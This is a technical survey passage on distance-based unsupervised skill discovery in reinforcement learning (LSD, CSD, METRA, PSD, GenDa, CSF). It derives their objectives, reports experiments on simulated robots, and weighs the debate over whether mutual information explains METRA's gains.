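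LSD drops the penalty, which leaves the average of Δ·z. On its own, this would make the problem worse, because training could raise the score without limit by scaling up φ. LSD therefore also forbids φ from stretching distances:

‖φ(x) − φ(y)‖ ≤ ‖x − y‖ for all states x and y.

A function with this property is called 1-Lipschitz. It follows that

Δ·z ≤ ‖Δ‖ ‖z‖ ≤ ‖s_T − s_0‖ ‖z‖.

With a label of length 1, the agent must change its state by at least 10 units to earn a total reward of 10. The total reward is limited only by how far the agent can get before the episode ends.

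The constraint has much less effect if the penalty stays. The best Δ is then still z, and two-dimensional labels from a standard normal distribution have an average length of about 1.25, so a typical skill needs to change the state by only about 1.25 units. This is probably why Ant still barely travelled when Park and colleagues added the constraint to DIAYN.

Unlike mutual information, a distance-based objective depends on the units of the state. Measuring joint angles in degrees instead of radians would make them count 57 times as much, and waving a leg could then earn more reward than walking. Park and colleagues divide each state variable by its standard deviation under a random policy. They acknowledge that the skills still depend on the shape of the region the agent can reach in these rescaled units.

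### A reward for every step

Δ is the sum of the changes in φ over the episode, because all the intermediate values cancel. The agent can therefore receive its reward one step at a time:

r = [φ(s') − φ(s)]·z.

Without discounting, these rewards add up to Δ·z. VIC's agent is rewarded only at the end of the episode, whereas LSD's agent gets a reward after each step that shows whether it moved in the right direction. The training loop is otherwise the same as DIAYN's, with φ in place of the discriminator and spectral normalisation to enforce the Lipschitz constraint.

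The formula resembles VISR's reward, φ(s)·z, but VISR fixes the length of φ(s) at one, so no state can be worth more than 1 however far away it is. To find out which differences mattered, Park and colleagues trained Ant with combinations of three choices:

- comparing φ with the label by squared distance, by VISR's normalised inner product or by LSD's plain inner product;
- using φ of one state or the difference between two;
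- applying the Lipschitz constraint or leaving it out.

State coverage fell drastically whenever a version lacked any one of LSD's three components.

### Choosing a skill for a goal

Since each label corresponds to a direction in the space of φ, the agent can head for a goal state g without further training. At every step, it computes

z = α [φ(g) − φ(s)] / ‖φ(g) − φ(s)‖

and acts under that label. The constant α sets the label's length, and Park and colleagues got the best results when it was about the average length in training. If the goal is only a position, they take the current state and replace its coordinates with the goal's.

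A similar shortcut in DIAYN is to give the goal to the discriminator and run the skill it predicts. But the agent learned where that skill leads from its usual starting point, so the skill may not reach the goal from elsewhere.

Park and colleagues compared the two shortcuts on a point agent that moves up to one unit along each axis per step. Training episodes lasted 10 steps. In the PointGoal test, the agent had 100 steps to reach a random goal. DIAYN-XYO is DIAYN with an x-y prior and the position hidden from the policy. The table shows the share of goals reached, averaged over eight training runs.

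| Furthest goal along each axis | LSD | DIAYN | DIAYN-XYO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| 80 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.15 |

DIAYN-XYO matched LSD on goals within the training range but fell behind on more distant ones. For those goals, its discriminator predicts labels that were very rare in training. At a range of 40, the predicted labels had an average length of 3.84, and only about one in 1,600 labels drawn from a standard normal distribution is that long. LSD avoids this problem because α keeps the label at a length that was common in training.

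The gap also appeared at short range when the agent had to visit four goals in a row. With each goal at most 10 units from the agent along either axis, LSD reached all four, while DIAYN-XYO averaged 2.09. A point in an open plane is an easy case for a method that follows straight lines, but the shortcut also worked on legged robots. On AntMultiGoals, it beat a controller trained to choose among LSD's skills.

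### Why discrete labels must average to zero

LSD's skills can all collapse into one if the discrete labels are one-hot vectors, because these labels do not average to zero. If every skill ends in the same state, Δ is the same for all of them, and the average reward is Δ·z̄, where z̄ is the average label. For four labels, z̄ is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), which has length ½, so the average reward can be as high as half the distance travelled.

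Suppose an agent can get 20 units away by going east but only 5 units by going north, west or south. If each of four skills takes a different direction, the average reward is at most (20 + 5 + 5 + 5)/4 = 8.75. If all four skills go east, φ can set Δ to (10, 10, 10, 10), which has length 20 and is therefore within the constraint. Every skill then earns 10, so the agent does better by ignoring its skill label.

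Park and colleagues avoid this by using −⅓ in place of each 0, which makes z̄ zero. Four identical skills now earn an average of zero, while skills that go in the four separate directions can still earn at least 8.75. Skill k earns the increase in the kth element of φ minus the average increase in the others.

### What LSD learned

With two-dimensional continuous labels, LSD's Ant ran far from its start in almost every direction, and its Humanoid walked or ran in many directions. On both bodies, LSD covered more cells than every other method compared, including those with an x-y prior. Longer training made LSD's HalfCheetah skills more useful for jumping hurdles but made DIAYN's and DADS's less useful.

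Continuous LSD learned almost nothing but locomotion, though. On Ant, φ followed the x and y coordinates and barely correlated with the leg joint angles. Legs swing back and forth, so their angles never get far from where they started, while changes in position add up. Using labels with three, four or five dimensions did not help, because several labels then represented the same direction.

Discrete labels gave more variety. Of Ant's 16 skills, five walked, six turned, three held a pose and two flipped over. Each discrete label has its own element of φ to increase relative to the others, which encourages the agent to vary more than its position on the floor. Park and colleagues also tested discrete skills on two tasks, and LSD beat DIAYN and DADS both at turning Ant to a given angle and at turning or flipping it to a given orientation.

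### CSD: distance as difficulty

Euclidean distance gives equal weight to easy and hard state changes of the same size, which is why LSD's robot arm moved its gripper but not the object.

Controllability-aware Skill Discovery (CSD), the method in *Controllability-Aware Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, makes hard changes count for more. It trains a model that predicts the next state as a normal distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance matrix Σ(s), and defines the distance from s to s' as

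d(s,s') = (s' − μ(s))ᵀ Σ(s)⁻¹ (s' − μ(s)).

Apart from scaling and a correction that depends on Σ, this distance is −log q(s'|s), so unlikely transitions count as long ones. Suppose the gripper usually lands within 5 centimetres of the model's prediction, and the object within a millimetre. An unexpected centimetre of movement then counts as 0.04 for the gripper and 100 for the object. As the agent learns to push the object, the model assigns these movements higher probability, their distance shrinks, and harder changes become more rewarding.

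This formula is not a true distance, since its value from s to s' can be larger than its value from s' to s. The paper proves that any non-negative function d can be used, because limiting φ by d has the same effect as limiting it by some true distance that never exceeds d.

In the Kitchen environment, a simulated robot arm can do tasks such as opening cabinets, moving a kettle and turning on a light. With 16 discrete labels and no task reward, CSD's skills completed about 10 of 13 such tasks, against 4 for DIAYN, 2 for LSD and none for DADS. LSD did worse than DIAYN, so rewarding distance doesn't help if the distance measures the wrong thing. CSD's distances changed during training as intended. They were large for sliding open a cabinet until the agent could do it, and the agent then moved on to the kettle and the microwave.

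On the simulated tasks with objects on a table, CSD learned skills that moved the object even though φ received the full state. Simpler fixes to LSD, such as rescaling each state variable by how much it usually changes, did not produce such skills.

### METRA: replacing the divergence

Park and colleagues reached the same reward from a different direction in METRA, short for Metric-Aware Abstraction. Mutual information is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between p(s,z) and p(s)p(z). METRA replaces it with the Wasserstein distance, the cost of moving probability from one distribution to the other:

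I_W(S;Z) = W( p(s,z), p(s)p(z) ).

If every skill visits the same states, the two distributions are identical and I_W is zero. Otherwise, turning one distribution into the other requires moving probability from the states a skill visits to those the other skills visit, and I_W increases with the distance between these states.

Nobody can compute this cost directly for a robot, but a standard theorem, Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality, turns it into a maximisation:

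I_W(S;Z) = max over f of E[f(s,z)] under p(s,z) − E[f(s,z)] under p(s)p(z),

where f must be 1-Lipschitz. The function f scores how well a state and a label go together. The first average covers the pairs that occurred, and the second covers the same states with labels drawn at random. An agent could train on this formula as it stands, but each reward would then require an average over many random labels. The METRA paper avoids that in three steps:

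1. Write f(s,z) as an inner product, φ(s)·ψ(z), with φ and ψ both 1-Lipschitz. With enough dimensions, such products can approximate any continuous f.
2. Count only the last state of the episode, as VIC does, and split the total into steps.
3. Set ψ(z) to z.

The result is

I_W(S_T;Z) ≈ max over φ of E[ Σ (φ(s') − φ(s))·(z − z̄) ].

When the labels average to zero, each term equals LSD's reward. LSD and CSD therefore optimise the same kind of quantity as METRA, but with different distances. The derivation also explains LSD's zero-mean labels, which had seemed ad hoc, because the formula subtracts the mean label z̄. Zheng and colleagues later reinterpreted METRA as a mutual information method.

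### Distance in time steps

Euclidean distance works poorly when states are camera images, because it measures how much the pixels change, not how far the robot has moved. METRA instead uses temporal distance, the smallest number of steps needed to get from one state to another, which doesn't depend on how states are represented.

Measuring temporal distance between all pairs of states would be hopeless, but it is enough to limit φ on single steps:

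‖φ(s) − φ(s')‖ ≤ 1 whenever the agent can get from s to s' in one step.

If φ changes by at most 1 on each step, then φ(u) and φ(v) are at most k apart whenever v is k steps away from u. Conversely, if this bound holds for every k, it holds for k = 1, so φ changes by at most 1 on each step.

METRA trains as follows:

1. Draw a label for each episode, run the policy and store the transitions.
2. Update φ to increase the average of (φ(s') − φ(s))·z + λ·min(ε, 1 − ‖φ(s) − φ(s')‖²).
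3. Raise λ if φ tends to exceed the limit, and lower it otherwise.
4. Update the policy with soft actor-critic on the reward (φ(s') − φ(s))·z.

The weight λ sets how heavily the objective penalises φ for breaking the limit. Because the constant ε is small (0.001 in the experiments), keeping φ well inside the limit adds almost nothing to the objective.

For example, suppose two equally likely skills have labels +1 and −1, and φ is one-dimensional. If the skills end in states a and b respectively, the average total reward is ½[φ(a) − φ(b)], which is at most half the number of steps between a and b.

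| End states of the two skills | Steps apart | Mutual information | Highest METRA score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two postures | 5 | 0.69 nats | 2.5 |
| Two places | 100 | 0.69 nats | 50 |

Mutual information is the same in both cases, but METRA's score is 20 times higher for the places if the agent can reach them before the episode ends.

### Locomotion from camera images

Park and colleagues tested METRA on Ant and HalfCheetah with ordinary state inputs, and on Quadruped, Humanoid and Kitchen with camera images alone. They compared it with 11 earlier methods: DIAYN, DADS, CIC and LSD among the skill discovery methods, six that mainly explore, and LEXA, which learns to reach goal images. Most comparisons used eight training runs per method.

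METRA was the only method to learn locomotion from images on Quadruped and Humanoid, which the METRA paper describes as a first for unsupervised reinforcement learning. LSD found locomotion skills on Ant and HalfCheetah but failed with images. Since the two methods share a reward formula, their different results are fairly direct evidence that changing the distance helped, though METRA also enforces its constraint differently.

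METRA also achieved better coverage than the exploration methods in most of the environments. That comparison measured total coverage, which favours exploration methods, over equal computing time. The exploration methods did reasonably well in Kitchen but failed to cover the floor on Ant and Humanoid. A robot with many joints can always find another unfamiliar pose, so it can get a novelty bonus without travelling across the floor.

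METRA's skills were best or nearly best on five later tasks that used a trained controller. METRA also beat LEXA on five goal-reaching tasks without further training, by choosing labels from φ as LSD does.

The coloured floor in the locomotion tests may have helped by making location visible. *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) later ran METRA on a humanoid with a high-dimensional state, and its success rate was zero. METRA succeeded only with extra guidance, either from unlabelled data or from a restriction on which variables the skills could vary. Temporal distance can make an x-y prior unnecessary, but does not always.

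### The longest directions come first

METRA's label usually has far fewer dimensions than the state, so φ leaves out most of the state and keeps the parts that take longest to traverse. If a robot needs 100 steps to cross its reachable area from east to west, 80 from north to south and 5 to go from crouching to standing, a two-dimensional φ scores highest on the objective when it represents the robot's position on the floor and ignores its posture.

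Principal component analysis finds the few directions in which data vary most. The METRA paper proves that METRA does the same for temporal distance if φ, its learned representation of states, is linear, the objective is squared, and the reachable states form an ellipsoid in a space where straight-line distance equals temporal distance. Real robots do not meet these conditions, but φ still learned the x and y coordinates on both Ant and the image-based Humanoid.

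A larger label space lets METRA also learn directions along which states are less far apart. Park and colleagues trained it on Ant and HalfCheetah with up to four continuous dimensions or 24 discrete labels, and the skills generally became more varied as the number grew. The skills learned with discrete labels included backflips and static postures.

### Slow skills

These rewards also encourage the agent to move fast. Doubling the length of a label doubles every reward under it, so the best behaviour is the same for z and 2z, and the agent has no reason to move slowly for a short label. METRA sets the length of continuous labels to 1. Since φ can change by at most 1 per step, the agent earns the maximum reward only if φ moves by 1 in the label's direction at every step.

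Atanassov, Yu and colleagues wanted skills they could run on a real four-legged robot, an ANYmal, and full speed was too aggressive for it. Atanassov, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Constrained Skill Discovery*, therefore put back the norm penalty that LSD had dropped and kept the Lipschitz constraint. The agent now has to match both the direction and the length of the label:

maximise −½‖Δ − z‖², with ‖Δ‖ ≤ ‖s_T − s_0‖.

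Longer labels give faster skills. The labels had lengths of up to 50, so matching the longest required the state to change by at least 50 units. This suggests that the penalty does not prevent travel if the labels are long enough. With labels of length 1.25, the agent can satisfy the same formula while barely moving.

The constraint sets only a minimum distance, so a robot could still travel much further than its label requires. Atanassov and colleagues also penalised energy use and rough movements, which discouraged unnecessary speed. Their method covered more of the state space than LSD and METRA, and the real robot could walk to chosen points without further training. *Divide, Discover, Deploy* (2025) combines the two approaches by training on a weighted sum of METRA's objective and one that matches the label's length.

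### Skills that repeat

A skill that returns to its starting state receives zero total reward from METRA over the cycle, because φ(s_T) − φ(s_0) is then zero. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery* encountered this problem when trying to build on METRA to learn from recorded motions, and used DIAYN instead. Walking avoids it only if the state includes the robot's position, because a steady gait repeats the same motion relative to the robot's body.

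Periodic Skill Discovery (PSD) replaces straight lines in the space of φ with circles. Park, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Periodic Skill Discovery*, give the policy a number L in place of a direction, and the agent should repeat its movements every 2L steps. The representation φ_L maps states to a circle of diameter L. Training pushes states L steps apart to opposite sides of the circle, and limits each single step to a length of

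L sin(π/2L),

which is the side of a regular polygon with 2L corners. For L = 20, a full cycle takes 40 steps of length 1.57. The reward is exp(−κδ²), where δ is the difference between the actual length of a step and this target and κ is a constant, so moving too fast costs as much as moving too slowly. The method also widens the range of L during training, as long as the agent performs well at the limits of the range.

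On Ant, L = 20 produced about five cycles in 200 steps, as expected. In later tasks, a controller chose L to jump irregularly spaced hurdles or to walk over ground with varying friction. The table gives average returns over ten runs.

| Task | DIAYN | DADS | CSD | METRA | PSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, hurdles | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 |
| Walker2D, hurdles | 2.6 | 1.9 | 4.1 | 3.1 | 5.4 |
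| HalfCheetah, friction | 13.2 | 12.4 | 12.5 | 30.1 | 43.4 |
| Walker2D, friction | 4.6 | 1.6 | 5.3 | 5.2 | 8.7 |

PSD had the highest average on every task, although results varied widely between runs on HalfCheetah. PSD does not reward travel, so all five methods received an extra reward for forward speed, which meant the comparison was not fully unsupervised. Adding METRA's reward to PSD's removes the need for this extra reward. The policy then takes both z, which sets the direction of travel, and L, which sets the rhythm of the gait.

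### One-way journeys and straight lines

The temporal distance between two states can depend on the direction of travel. A robot might fall off a ledge in one step and need 60 steps to climb back. Distances in the space of φ are symmetric, so φ can separate the top from the bottom by at most the smaller of the two distances, which is 1. The 60-step climb can therefore earn almost no reward.

Park and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say that movements in their test environments are mostly reversible. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) gives a short proof that no symmetric distance can exactly match the number of steps between two states if one direction takes more steps than the other. METRA needs only an upper limit on distances in φ, not an exact match, so its constraint remains valid but may be far too strict.

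The METRA paper suggests a quasimetric as a remedy, a distance that can differ by direction but still obeys the triangle inequality. *Learning The Minimum Action Distance* (2025) supports such distances and also criticises earlier methods for embedding states symmetrically. It learns distances rather than skills, so it does not show how much a quasimetric would improve METRA's skills.

METRA's other theoretical limit comes from setting ψ(z) to z, so each label rewards progress along one straight line in the space of φ. The robot's path across the floor can still curve, because φ is nonlinear, but the restriction may reduce the variety of skills. The METRA paper proposes returning to the fuller objective, which uses a learned ψ and resembles contrastive learning.

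*Group-Invariant Unsupervised Skill Discovery* (2026) keeps METRA's reward and temporal distance but builds the environment's symmetries into φ. For example, rotating the environment by 90 degrees does not change how many steps it takes to get from one place to another. If φ and the policy respect that symmetry, the agent does not have to learn to walk north, south, east and west separately.

### Old labels in stored data

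METRA needs a lot of experience. It makes only one training update for every 16 environment steps on Quadruped and Humanoid, and one for every four in Kitchen. More updates per step normally let an agent learn more from the same data, but *Learning Generalizable Skill Policy with Data-Efficient Unsupervised RL* (Park, Oh and colleagues, 2026) found that they can make METRA unstable.

Their explanation is that stored labels go out of date. Suppose an early episode ran under the label (1, 0), and φ has since changed so that the same episode now points in the direction (0, 1). METRA still trains on it as an example of (1, 0). Their method, GenDa, relabels each stored episode with its current direction:

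z = [φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)] / ‖φ(s_T) − φ(s_0)‖.

GenDa computes the new labels with a slowly updated copy of φ to keep training steady. Relabelling brings back the risk of collapse, because the new labels no longer have to average to zero. If φ sent every episode in the same direction, every episode would match its new label perfectly. GenDa therefore adds a term that spreads the directions apart.

GenDa also changes what the policy observes. METRA's training episodes all start from the same place, and a skill that walks in one direction from there may do something different when it starts elsewhere. GenDa gives the policy an encoding of the state that leaves out what φ already contains, which is mostly position. This resembles the older practice of hiding the coordinates, but nobody has to specify which variables to hide.

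In the tests below, a controller used frozen skills to reach random goals. Observations of the bodies were ordinary states. Dog is a simulated dog with 226 state variables and 38 actions, and CSF is the contrastive successor features method of Zheng and colleagues. The figures are success rates averaged over four runs.

| Body | Starting place | CSF | METRA | GenDa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Fixed | 0.35 | 0.52 | 0.83 |
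| Humanoid | Random | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Quadruped | Fixed | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Quadruped | Random | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.35 |
| Dog | Fixed | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Dog | Random | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.53 |

The change in what the policy observes explains at least part of the large gaps with random starts. On Quadruped, a version of GenDa without that change still covered a large area in pretraining but struggled from random starts. A version without relabelling failed to learn useful skills efficiently.

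On Humanoid, GenDa's skills reached 73% of goals from the fixed start after 2 million pretraining steps, already more than METRA's 52%, and 83% after 10 million. GenDa also benefited from more frequent updates, which fits the explanation about outdated labels.

GenDa keeps METRA's preference for large movements. Park, Oh and colleagues acknowledge that this hinders the small, precise movements a robot needs to handle objects, and suggest combining GenDa with a method such as PSD that can control the size of a movement.

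## Does METRA's success count against mutual information?

Park and colleagues built METRA because they thought mutual information was the wrong objective, since it doesn't account for distance, and METRA's results seemed to support them. Zheng and colleagues replied in 2025 that mutual information can largely explain METRA's gains. They compared METRA's theory with the losses it trains on, then built a similar method without the Wasserstein distance.

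Mutual information is a much better explanation of how METRA learns its representation φ than of how it trains its policy.

### A limit on the average step

In METRA's theory, φ may change by at most 1 on any single step. Enforcing this exactly would take a separate penalty weight for every pair of neighbouring states, but METRA uses one weight, λ, for all of them. Zheng and colleagues argue that a single weight enforces the limit only on average:

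E[ ‖φ(s') − φ(s)‖² ] ≤ 1.

They prove that the average is exactly 1 for the best φ, since otherwise scaling φ up would raise the score. To check this, they trained METRA on Ant for 20 million steps and sampled 10,000 stored transitions, which gave an average of 0.9884. The individual values were spread out, which they take as evidence that φ exceeds the limit on some steps.

The difference matters because the limit on single steps ties φ to temporal distance. If 1% of transitions had a squared length of 50.5 and the rest had 0.5, the average would still be 1, but the agent could sometimes move about seven units in φ-space in one step.

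Zheng and colleagues drop the minimum from METRA's penalty term, λ·min(ε, 1 − ‖φ(s') − φ(s)‖²), because ε is only 0.001. But the minimum limits the credit for a short step to 0.001, so short steps can hardly make up for long ones. If λ settles to a steady value, the average excess over the limit can be no more than 0.001. An average of 0.9884 would therefore also result if nearly every step were close to its own limit. The spread of values suggests that training doesn't fully enforce the limit, but METRA's constraint is still stricter than one on the average alone.

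### The representation loss as a contrastive bound

Contrastive learning trains a model to give matching pairs a higher score than mismatched ones. Here the pairs consist of a transition and a skill label. Write u = φ(s') − φ(s) for the latent step, the change in φ over one time step, and let the score be u·z. One can turn this score into a discriminator that sees both states:

q(z|s,s') = p(z) exp(u·z) / E[exp(u·z')],

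where the average is over labels z' drawn at random. Putting this into the usual variational lower bound gives

I(S,S';Z) ≥ E[u·z] − E[ log E[exp(u·z')] ].

The first term is high when latent steps point in the direction of their own labels. The second subtracts a measure of how well the same steps match random labels.

METRA's loss for φ has the same first term, but replaces the second with a penalty on ‖u‖², weighted by λ. For unit-length labels spread evenly over all directions in d dimensions, the second term is approximately ‖u‖²/(2d) when u is short. The two losses therefore agree to second order, apart from a constant, if λ = 1/(2d). With two-dimensional labels, the slope of the second term against ‖u‖² should be 0.25. Zheng and colleagues measured 0.2309 on Ant.

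The match is looser than this suggests. METRA adjusts λ during training, so λ need not equal 1/(2d). The approximation is also most accurate for very short steps, where taking the minimum makes METRA's penalty almost flat.

A direct substitution is better evidence. Zheng and colleagues replaced METRA's loss for φ with the contrastive bound, kept the rest of the method, and found that the ant covered as much ground as before. So at least on Ant, an agent can learn a good φ from a mutual information bound without METRA's explicit constraint.

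They also found that METRA's latent steps pointed evenly in all directions, as contrastive learning would predict. This is weaker support because the labels are spread evenly, so any method whose steps follow their labels would produce the same pattern.

### The penalty missing from the policy's reward

Earlier mutual information methods train both the model and the policy with the same kind of bound. METRA rewards the policy with only the first term of the contrastive bound, u·z.

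For two-dimensional labels of length 1, the missing term can be calculated exactly. The average of exp(r cos θ) over all angles θ is I₀(r), a modified Bessel function. A latent step of length r in the direction of its label would therefore receive a reward of r − ln I₀(r) under the full bound.

| Length of latent step | METRA's reward | Missing term | Reward under the full bound |
|---|---|---|---|
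| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.82 | 1.18 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.30 | 1.70 |
| 10 | 10 | 7.94 | 2.06 |

Lengthening the step from 1 to 10 raises METRA's reward from 1 to 10, but the full reward only from 0.76 to 2.06. The full reward is unbounded, but doubling the length of a long step adds only about 0.35 nats.

METRA keeps most latent steps far shorter than 10, so the difference is usually smaller in practice than the table suggests. But the missing term also matters for short steps. Suppose the agent's steps still match their labels poorly, with the cosine of the angle between them averaging 0.5. Training φ on the full bound then scales a typical step to a length of about 1.16. If the agent next learns to move 10% faster in the same directions, METRA's reward rises from 0.58 to 0.64, but the full reward falls from 0.268 to 0.266.

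More generally, training φ on the full bound already gives it the best scale for the agent's current steps, so lengthening them all slightly cannot raise the bound. The agent can raise it only by aiming its steps better. Park and colleagues criticised this insensitivity to distance, and dropping the second term removes it from the policy's reward.

LSD made a similar change in 2022. For short steps, ln I₀(r) is about r²/4, which penalises squared length much like the term LSD dropped when deriving its method from VIC.

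Zheng and colleagues call the missing term "anti-exploration" and interpret its removal as an information bottleneck, an objective that keeps information about one variable while discarding the rest. They argue that METRA's policy reward is a lower bound on

I(S,S';Z) − I(S,S';φ(S') − φ(S)),

so that the agent increases what a transition reveals about the label while reducing what the latent step reveals about the transition. The derivation is only approximate. It assumes that the average squared length of the policy's steps stays at 1, which sets aside the very effect in the table. For continuous features the second information term is also normally infinite, because the transition determines the latent step exactly. It is simpler to say that METRA omits a penalty on length, since for evenly spread labels the missing term depends on nothing else.

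### Contrastive successor features

Zheng and colleagues used this analysis to design contrastive successor features (CSF). CSF trains as follows:

1. Draw a label of length 1 from all directions with equal probability, run the policy and store the transitions.
2. Update φ to raise the contrastive bound, using the other labels in the training batch as the random ones.
3. Update the successor features ψ(s,a,z), which predict the discounted sum of future latent steps.
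4. Update the policy to choose actions for which ψ(s,a,z)·z is high.

The policy's reward is still u·z, as in METRA. CSF learns φ with the contrastive bound. Its successor features work much as in VISR, but they sum changes in φ.

CSF also multiplies the second term of the bound by 5 when it trains φ. The result is a looser but still valid lower bound on mutual information, because the second term can only lower the total. On Ant, weights of 2, 5 and 10 gave better coverage than weights of 1 or less, so the plain bound, which has a weight of 1, was not the best objective even for φ.

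Zheng and colleagues compared CSF with METRA, CIC, DIAYN, DADS and VISR in six environments, with ten training runs each. Five of the environments came from the METRA experiments, and the sixth was Robobin, in which a simulated robot arm reaches for objects and pushes them.

- **Coverage:** CSF roughly matched METRA in four environments, did much better on Robobin and did worse on Quadruped.
- **Reaching goals without further training:** CSF did better on Ant but somewhat worse on Quadruped, Humanoid and Kitchen. The score was the share of time the agent stayed at the goal, so an agent that ran past it got little credit.
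- **Tasks with a trained controller:** CSF did better when Ant had to visit several goals and worse when Quadruped had to reach one. The other results were close, and CSF beat every method except METRA on all the tasks.

CSF may not be easier to tune than METRA, even though it removes three settings and adds only one. METRA's coverage on Ant hardly changed when Zheng and colleagues varied the three settings that CSF removes, though they used only two runs for each value. CSF is sensitive to the weight it adds, and more sensitive than METRA to the number of label dimensions.

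### What mutual information leaves unexplained

Two further experiments on Ant tested which parts of CSF are necessary. In one, Zheng and colleagues restored the missing term to the policy's reward, so that they trained the agent on mutual information alone. CSF then failed to discover skills. They left most of the method unchanged, so this is strong evidence that training the policy requires something besides the mutual information bound.

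In the other, they changed the formula for the score u·z. One version replaced φ(s') − φ(s) with a single network that took both states as input. Two others used scores based on squared or absolute distance. Coverage collapsed in all three.

The failure of the single network is the most informative. Such a network can represent any difference φ(s') − φ(s) and many other functions, so in principle it can estimate mutual information at least as accurately. If a good estimate were enough, this version should have worked. It probably failed in part because it could reward the agent every time it shook a leg. Differences in φ cancel when the agent returns to where it started, so under that form of reward, shaking a leg earns nothing over a full cycle.

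The evidence therefore supports part of each position. An agent can learn φ with a mutual information bound, without METRA's Wasserstein derivation. But the successful policy reward adds up changes in φ and grows in proportion to their length, and mutual information requires neither property. The second term of CSF's contrastive loss also limits how far φ can move per step, so CSF retains much of METRA's distance constraint in a softer form. In their work on GenDa, Park, Oh and colleagues class both CSF and METRA as "metric-aware" methods.

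*Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* reviews five methods that combine mutual information with another source of guidance. It concludes that mutual information organises behaviours into a set of skills, while recorded motions, task rewards or competitive games make the behaviours useful. CSF fits this description if its reward for moving far counts as the extra guidance. *Reference Grounded Skill Discovery*, which builds on DIAYN, also accepts the distance argument against mutual information and uses recorded motions to give the skills meaning.

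### Independent tests and harder environments

The GenDa experiments of Park, Oh and colleagues also independently compare CSF and METRA. With ordinary states and a fixed start, METRA had the higher success rate on both Quadruped and Humanoid, but CSF's Humanoid results varied so much between runs that the gap there may be chance. With images, METRA scored 0.60 on Quadruped and CSF scored 0.40, while the two were nearly equal on Humanoid (0.35 for METRA and 0.36 for CSF). In an easy maze, CSF had the higher average on both bodies, again with very large variation.

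These results fit the rough parity that Zheng and colleagues reported, including METRA's advantage on Quadruped. CSF and METRA also both failed on a simulated fish, as they had on the dog, while GenDa had a success rate of 0.79 on the fish. Since GenDa keeps METRA's reward, problems that the two methods share can matter more than the choice between CSF and METRA.

Environments with randomness or many objects are a harder test. Zheng and colleagues argue for keeping mutual information partly because of how it handles randomness. But CSF gives its policy the same form of reward as METRA, so any such advantage has to come through φ. They tried both methods on a MiniHack task in which an agent moves between five rooms. The layout changes at random, the agent sees only part of it, and the actions are discrete. Neither method performed consistently. The task combines several difficulties, so we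 can't tell from the result whether randomness was the cause. Zheng and colleagues also leave open whether CSF can scale to environments with many more objects.

### When are distinguishable skills useful?

Two theoretical papers from 2026 clarify when high mutual information should help with later tasks. *Unifying Goal-Conditioned RL and Unsupervised Skill Learning via Control-Maximization* (Modirshanechi, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2026) connects mutual information to reaching goals in environments with finitely many states. Suppose there are 100 possible goals, and the agent has 50 skills that each reliably end in a different state. If the agent uses each skill for two of the goals, the final state carries log 50, or 3.91 nats, of information about the goal, and the agent reaches half of its goals. The paper's bounds show that any agent whose final state carries this much information about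 the goal does at least as well, provided that aiming for a goal never makes the agent less likely to reach it.

The guarantee depends on choosing the right kind of mutual information. If the agent must be at the goal at one exact moment, the skills need to lead to different states at that moment. Skills that take different paths to the same place can maximise mutual information with the path and still be useless for this task. If the agent only has to reach the goal before a deadline, the theory is less complete, and the best form of mutual information is still unknown.

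These results count a near miss the same as a distant one. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) shows what changes when nearby states have similar rewards. The paper has co-authors from both sides of the debate, since Levine co-wrote the METRA paper and Eysenbach co-wrote the reply.

They start with a finite environment in which each state's reward is an independent random number with mean zero and a variance equal to the number of states. Once the agent knows the rewards, it picks its best skill, which earns on average at least about half the mutual information in nats. With 50 equally likely skills that are perfectly distinguishable, the guaranteed average is about 1.9, whereas a skill picked at random would average zero. Even a tiny difference between skills can be useful here, because neighbouring states have unrelated rewards.

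The guarantee doesn't carry over to continuous states with smooth rewards. Ji and colleagues prove that in some environments, any number of distinct skills fit into an arbitrarily small region. For example, a thousand perfectly distinguishable skills within one centimetre would have 6.91 nats of mutual information, but if the reward changes by at most 1 per metre, their average rewards differ by at most 0.01. Two skills that stay ten metres apart have at most 0.69 nats, but their average rewards can differ by as much as 10.

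## Can people steer discovery towards skills they care about?

A skill can be easy to recognise, or take a robot a long way, and still be useless or dangerous. In *Guiding Skill Discovery with Foundation Models*, Yang, Moerland and colleagues (2025) trained METRA on a simulated cheetah from camera images. The cheetah flipped over in more than 70% of episodes, which could damage a real robot. People can influence which skills are learned by choosing which states the skills should cover, as in EDL, or by giving the discriminator only the robot's position, as with the x-y prior. Both require someone to specify in advance which states or variables matter. Other methods try to infer this from recordings, written descriptions or ratings.

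### Deciding which differences count

Klemsdal, Herland and Murad (2021), in *Learning Task Agnostic Skills with Data-driven Guidance*, learn a substitute for the x-y prior. They supply ten 1,000-step recordings of an expert policy, along with states from a random policy. A linear map compresses each state to three or five numbers, and a classifier uses these to guess which policy the state came from. They then discard the classifier and train DIAYN with a discriminator that receives only the compressed state. The recordings determine which differences between skills can earn a reward, but the agent gets no reward for copying the expert.

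In one test, each simulated body learned 50 skills, and each skill ran for up to 1,000 steps. On HalfCheetah, plain DIAYN's best skills went 77 units forwards and 10 backwards, averaged over five training runs. With states compressed to five numbers, these distances rose to 121 and 129. The expert had trained to run forwards, so the method found a useful behaviour, running backwards, that was not in the recordings. But the middle half of the skills still ended within about seven units of the start.

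The guidance failed on Ant. The learned skills hardly moved the ant with or without it, although a good policy trained on the task reward moves it hundreds of units. Klemsdal and colleagues inspected the linear map and found that it had kept the velocities of the ant's eight joints as well as its forward velocity, so the agent could make its skills distinguishable by twitching its legs. The classifier keeps whatever separates an expert from a random policy, including features that don't make the expert useful.

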